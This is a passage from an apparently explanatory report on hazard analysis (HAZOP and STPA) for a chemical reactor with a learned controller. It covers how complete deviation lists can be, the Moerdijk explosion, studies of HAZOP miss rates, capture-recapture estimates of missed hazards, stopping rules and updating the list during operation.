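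The simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on the plant. A team can check a quick model's findings in a detailed simulator, but it can't check the detailed simulator's findings by overheating a real reactor. It can instead test the assumption behind the finding. In this case, an engineer could briefly open the coolant valve fully while the reactor is steady and read the flow meter to see whether the pump can supply the extra 10%.

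## Can a deviation list be complete?

A deviation list can be complete in three senses, but a review team can hope to achieve only the first two.

| Complete in | Meaning for the example reactor | Can the team establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Any wrong coolant setpoint fits at least one guide word or STPA category | Yes, by logic |
| Process effects | The list has a row for every harmful thing the reactor can do, such as overheat or overfill | Mostly, from physics and experience |
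| Situations | The list names every feed, fault and sequence of events that would lead the controller to cause one of those effects | No |

Pasman and Rogers (2016), in *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse*, write that STPA's four questions about each control action "guarantee completeness". The questions do cover every category, but they don't help a team think of an unrecorded feed grade. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, set a more modest standard by asking that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

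### The argument from process effects

There is a good case that a deviation list need only cover every process effect. A learned controller can affect the example reactor only through feed, coolant and preheat, and the reactor can go wrong in only a few ways. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the list for pressure vessels from API RP 14C, a standard for offshore safety systems. Its seven entries are high pressure, low pressure, liquid overflow, gas blowby (gas escaping through the liquid outlet), leaks, high temperature and low temperature.

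An ordinary HAZOP covers such effects whatever the controller does. The trip at 94 °C cuts the feed whether the reactor overheated because of a blocked strainer or because the network learned a false effect. If a separate safeguard handles each effect whatever its cause, the team doesn't need to list the causes inside the network. Plants already treat operators this way. They don't list every misunderstanding that could lead someone to close the wrong valve, because the same relief valve protects the vessel in each case.

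This argument holds for many hazards, and it is the main reason a plant can reasonably use a network that nobody fully understands. It fails where an effect has no safeguard, where two safeguards interfere with each other, or where a safeguard acts too slowly or has to act too often.

The example reactor has no trip for low temperature, so nothing stops unreacted feed from building up if the network averages two operating practices and keeps the reactor cold. The high-temperature trip acts too late to prevent the buildup. The team needs either a new safeguard, such as a trip that stops the feed when the reactor is too cold, or a list of the ways the controller could cause the buildup.

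Safeguards that each work alone can fail when two effects occur at once. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* analyses a 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene after a catalyst change, and the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, so an automatic system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out. The protection systems worked as their designers intended, but closing the route also trapped the gas, and the pressure kept rising.

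A worksheet with one row per effect could list a safeguard for "overflow" and another for "high pressure" without showing that one disables the other. Seven effects make only 21 pairs, so a team can check them all for such conflicts. This check is more useful with a learned controller, which may move several variables at once.

The pressure at Moerdijk finally rose too fast for the relief devices. Suppose the example reactor's trip takes 30 seconds to stop the feed. If the reactor is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, it passes the trip temperature by only 0.25 °C before the feed stops. If accumulated feed is reacting and the temperature is rising by 20 °C a minute, the reactor passes the trip temperature by 10 °C in that time and keeps getting hotter.

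The argument also covers what can happen but not how often. Even if every effect has a working trip, the safety study may use the old controller's demand rate. To correct this, the team needs to measure how often the new controller brings the plant close to a trip, but it doesn't have to list the network's internal causes.

### What HAZOP teams miss

Ordinary HAZOPs don't always cover the effects either. Mukharror and colleagues gave eight teams the same drawing of a separator, a vessel that divides the fluid from a well into gas, water and condensate (light liquid hydrocarbons). The facilitators had between 4 and 19 years of experience. Guided by the API list, three process safety experts agreed on 54 valid scenarios. Each team found between 13 and 19 of them, or 29% on average.

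The experts' scenarios fell into 18 pairs of an effect and a type of cause, such as high pressure from a blocked outlet.

| Effect | Average share of teams that recorded each type of cause |
|---|---|
| High pressure | 37.5% |
| Liquid overflow | 28.1% |
| Gas blowby | 20.8% |
| Leak | 12.5% |
| Low pressure | 8.3% |
| High temperature | 0% |
| Low temperature | 0% |

No team recorded either temperature effect, although the standard lists both. A team can easily avoid such omissions by starting from a published list of effects.

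The teams probably overlooked less than the 29% implies. The experts' list includes the same closed valve three times, under high pressure, liquid overflow and corrosion, so a team that recorded it once could lose credit for two scenarios. Teams may also have considered some scenarios and dismissed them as not credible. The study covers only one vessel.

Other studies give very different figures. Mukharror and colleagues quote 22% from *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982). *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as the full set of hazards.

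Accident reviews start from scenarios that happened. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) used US Chemical Safety Board investigations to examine weaknesses in earlier hazard studies. According to MacGregor's *Results Matter*, the review covered 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common weakness was failure to identify credible causes. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies made after incidents commonly find that the earlier analysis had identified only half of the important scenarios.

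HAZOPs could miss far fewer than half of all scenarios even if half of accidents come from missed ones, because accidents are a biased sample. Suppose a team finds 95 of 100 equally likely scenarios, and its safeguards make each of those it found 19 times less likely to end in an accident. The 95 found scenarios then cause as many accidents as the five missed ones, so half of the accidents come from missed scenarios even though the list was 95% complete.

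MacGregor also compared HAZOP with a rival method at three oil and gas facilities. In the rival method, a facilitator follows the flow through the plant before the meeting and asks what happens if each component fails. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes and the rival method 1,682. MacGregor promotes the rival method, and at two of the facilities no team reviewed the causes it produced. At the third, a refinery unit where teams completed both reviews, the rival method listed more than twice as many causes but led to only about a third more recommendations. Many of the extra causes probably already had adequate safeguards.

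Some of the omissions were still serious. One HAZOP omitted all site-wide failures, such as loss of power or instrument air, and two omitted fire. AIChE's *PHAs common misses significant risks* also lists undocumented fire scenarios among ten common oversights.

### Leveson's argument and the defence of HAZOP

Leveson argues that the older methods look for failures and the deviations that lead to them, but software can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended. At Moerdijk, the control system was set up for normal operation and gave operators little or no help during start-up. It did not stop the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen the problems operators already have supervising automation.

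The best direct evidence for STPA over HAZOP is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes, on the carbon dioxide removal system of a fertilizer plant. Before the plant started up, an experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a seal gas valve whenever the methanator, a reactor further along the process, tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

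The comparison was partly unfair to HAZOP. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so it could not have come out ahead on that measure. A fairer test would include plants chosen without regard to what their HAZOPs had missed, and would also count what STPA missed. Leveson gives no such count, and acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

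The Process Improvement Institute, which leads HAZOPs for clients, says that a properly run HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios the other found.

The Institute attributes most missed scenarios to teams that never study start-up, shutdown or maintenance on a running plant. It says that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during such non-routine operation, and that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited have this gap. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, by two Institute staff (Tew and Bridges, 2017), estimates that most studies address less than 10% of the hazards of non-routine operation.

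Moerdijk fits both accounts, since the accident happened during start-up and involved automation that worked as designed. The disagreement is largely about whether to blame the method or the people using it. A plant owner has to rely on the HAZOPs that teams actually carry out. If four out of five leave out start-up, it doesn't help the owner much that a better HAZOP would have included it. The gap matters even more for a learned controller because it has little training data from start-ups.

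Neither method would easily have found the chemical cause at Moerdijk, because designers and operators all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites. Pasman and Rogers call such a scenario an unknown known, one that the team doesn't know about but somebody else does. A team reviewing a learned controller should therefore ask the controller's supplier what has gone wrong at other customers' plants.

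### Estimating what two teams missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many deviations are on neither. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, tag and release them, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose one team finds 30 deviations, a second team finds 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's deviations. If it also found half of all the deviations that exist, there must be 50. The general formula is

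N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number in common. Here N = 30 × 25 / 15 = 50. The two teams found 40 different deviations between them, so about ten remain.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every deviation is equally easy to find. Teams that use the same prompt list break both assumptions. If the prompts lead to only 50 of 100 deviations, the estimate can be correct for those 50 but will leave out the other 50.

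The estimate is also too low if some deviations are merely harder to find than others. In the next example, each team finds 80% of the easy deviations and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Deviations that exist | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 125 | 30 | 17 |

The formula gives 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53 deviations. The teams have found 43, so they would conclude that ten are left, when in fact 82 are. Most of the overlap comes from the easy deviations, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are.

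The eight HAZOP teams' results show how large this error can be. The teams recorded an average of 3.5 of the 18 pairs of effect and cause, and two teams had about 1.8 pairs in common on average. The capture-recapture estimate would therefore be about seven pairs in total instead of 18. All eight teams found high pressure from a blocked outlet, but eight of the 18 pairs were not on any team's worksheet.

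The Process Improvement Institute's result has the same weakness. The two teams used the same method, so they may well have missed the same scenarios. The chance that both miss a given major scenario is 0.25% only if each team misses 5% of them independently. Their agreement shows that the results are repeatable, but it doesn't show that they are complete.

Caseley and colleagues used capture-recapture on a real project. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a military vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

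| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The final result suggests that only one hazard had not been found. That estimate is probably too low, because both contractors worked to the same safety standard and used HAZOP and checklists. The estimated total also fell by 21 between the two comparisons. A different auditor matched the hazards each time, which may explain part of the fall.

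Matching hazards is difficult because teams describe them at different levels of detail. One contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful workplace, poor training and poor manuals. In MacGregor's refinery comparison, 593 HAZOP causes matched 446 causes from the other method. The estimated total number of causes is about 1,700 if the overlap is counted as 593 and about 2,300 if it is counted as 446.

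Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that the estimates can be far too high or far too low. The method is likely to overestimate when two teams look for different things. If plant engineers list mostly valve problems and network developers list mostly data problems, their lists of 30 and 25 deviations might share only five, which gives an estimate of 150 deviations in total.

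There appears to be no published use of capture-recapture on a learned controller. A plant that tries it should use one HAZOP team and one STPA team, so that the two are less likely to miss the same deviations. It should keep searching if the estimate of unfound deviations is large, but a small estimate would not prove that the list is complete.

### When to stop looking

A team needs a stopping rule because it can always imagine another situation. The simplest rule is to stop when new sessions turn up few new deviations. If a team finds 12, 5 and 2 in three successive sessions, continuing the pattern suggests one or two more.

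A tired team also finds little. In the first facility that MacGregor studied, the HAZOP listed about as many causes as the rival method in the first two sections of the plant, but only 39% and 20% as many in the last two. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired or short of time. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers recommend sessions of no more than half a day for this reason.

Another option is to estimate how many defects remain and use that to decide whether to inspect again, which *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (2001) discusses for software. This works for a hazard study only if the teams don't miss too many of the same deviations.

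A team can also test its list against failures it has not seen. Suppose a simulator search finds 20 distinct failures, and the engineers running it don't show them to the review team. If the team's list already includes 12 of them, the list covers 60% of the failures this search can find. The test is most useful when the missing eight have something in common, such as a delayed sensor, because the team can then look for more failures of that kind.

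For the example reactor, a reasonable rule for ending the study would have two parts. First, the team asks about each of the seven effects in normal running and in each of the nine special regimes identified earlier. That makes 70 questions, which take about six hours at five minutes each. Second, a fresh group spends half a day on the list without finding any deviation that needs a new safeguard. The study can still end if the group finds new causes that existing safeguards handle.

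A longer list isn't necessarily more complete. Pasman and Rogers describe an automated HAZOP program whose developers judged only about 10 to 30% of its scenarios correct and useful. A team given such a list would have to read through hundreds of useless rows to find the useful ones.

### Adding to the list during operation

Once the controller is running, the plant will produce situations that nobody imagined. Near misses, operator overrides, and switches to the fallback controller are especially useful for finding them.

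| Event on the example reactor | Matching row | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator adds coolant because the controller cut it at 87 °C while the reactor was warming | Coolant falls while the reactor is above 84 °C and warming | Updates the expected frequency and looks for the cause |
| Control system switches to the fallback after a pump change at normal load | None | Adds a row for pump changes |
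| Reactor reaches 93 °C and cools before it trips | Combined heating effect above 4 °C, if the controller's moves caused it | Investigates why the alarm response came so late |

The National Academies quote a US rule that requires companies to investigate any incident that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. Most overrides are far less serious, so the plant has to set its own lower threshold for recording and reviewing them.

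We can also use these records to estimate roughly how often new situations arise. Suppose the first three months produce 40 events of 12 kinds, and six of those kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15% (the Good–Turing estimate). If the log later contains 160 events and only four kinds have occurred once, the chance has fallen to about 2.5%. The estimate doesn't account for severity, so a new kind of event could still be a runaway reaction. It also assumes that the plant and the controller have stayed much the same.

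Operators can't override an error they don't notice, so the override log will contain few moves that are plausible but wrong. Fewer overrides may also mean that operators have started to trust the controller too much. Pasman and Rogers point out that operators usually know little about their plant's HAZOP results and sometimes have no access to them. Operators who can read the deviation list can report events that aren't on it.

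Plants commonly repeat a HAZOP every five years, by which time a controller updated weekly would be on about its 260th version. IChemE's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* describes a shorter "Delta HAZOP", which concentrates on subtle and creeping changes and requires at least one earlier HAZOP of the operating plant. This type of review could suit a controller that changes gradually, if the team compares the current version with the one it originally reviewed.

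Repeated reviews seem to help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* (2025) reports that HAZOP teams identified safeguards more completely in later revalidations. Completeness in that study ranged from about 12% to 83%, according to Mukharror and colleagues. Missed safeguards also weaken the argument from process effects, which depends on the team knowing what protects the plant against each effect.

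The team can update the list before something goes wrong. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes in them. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst could have prompted a new test of whether it reacted with ethylbenzene. On the example reactor, engineers could check each month that 1% more coolant still lowers the temperature by about 0.4 °C. If the effect has fallen to 0.3 °C, the team should recalculate every row that relies on cooling, even if the operators haven't overridden the controller.
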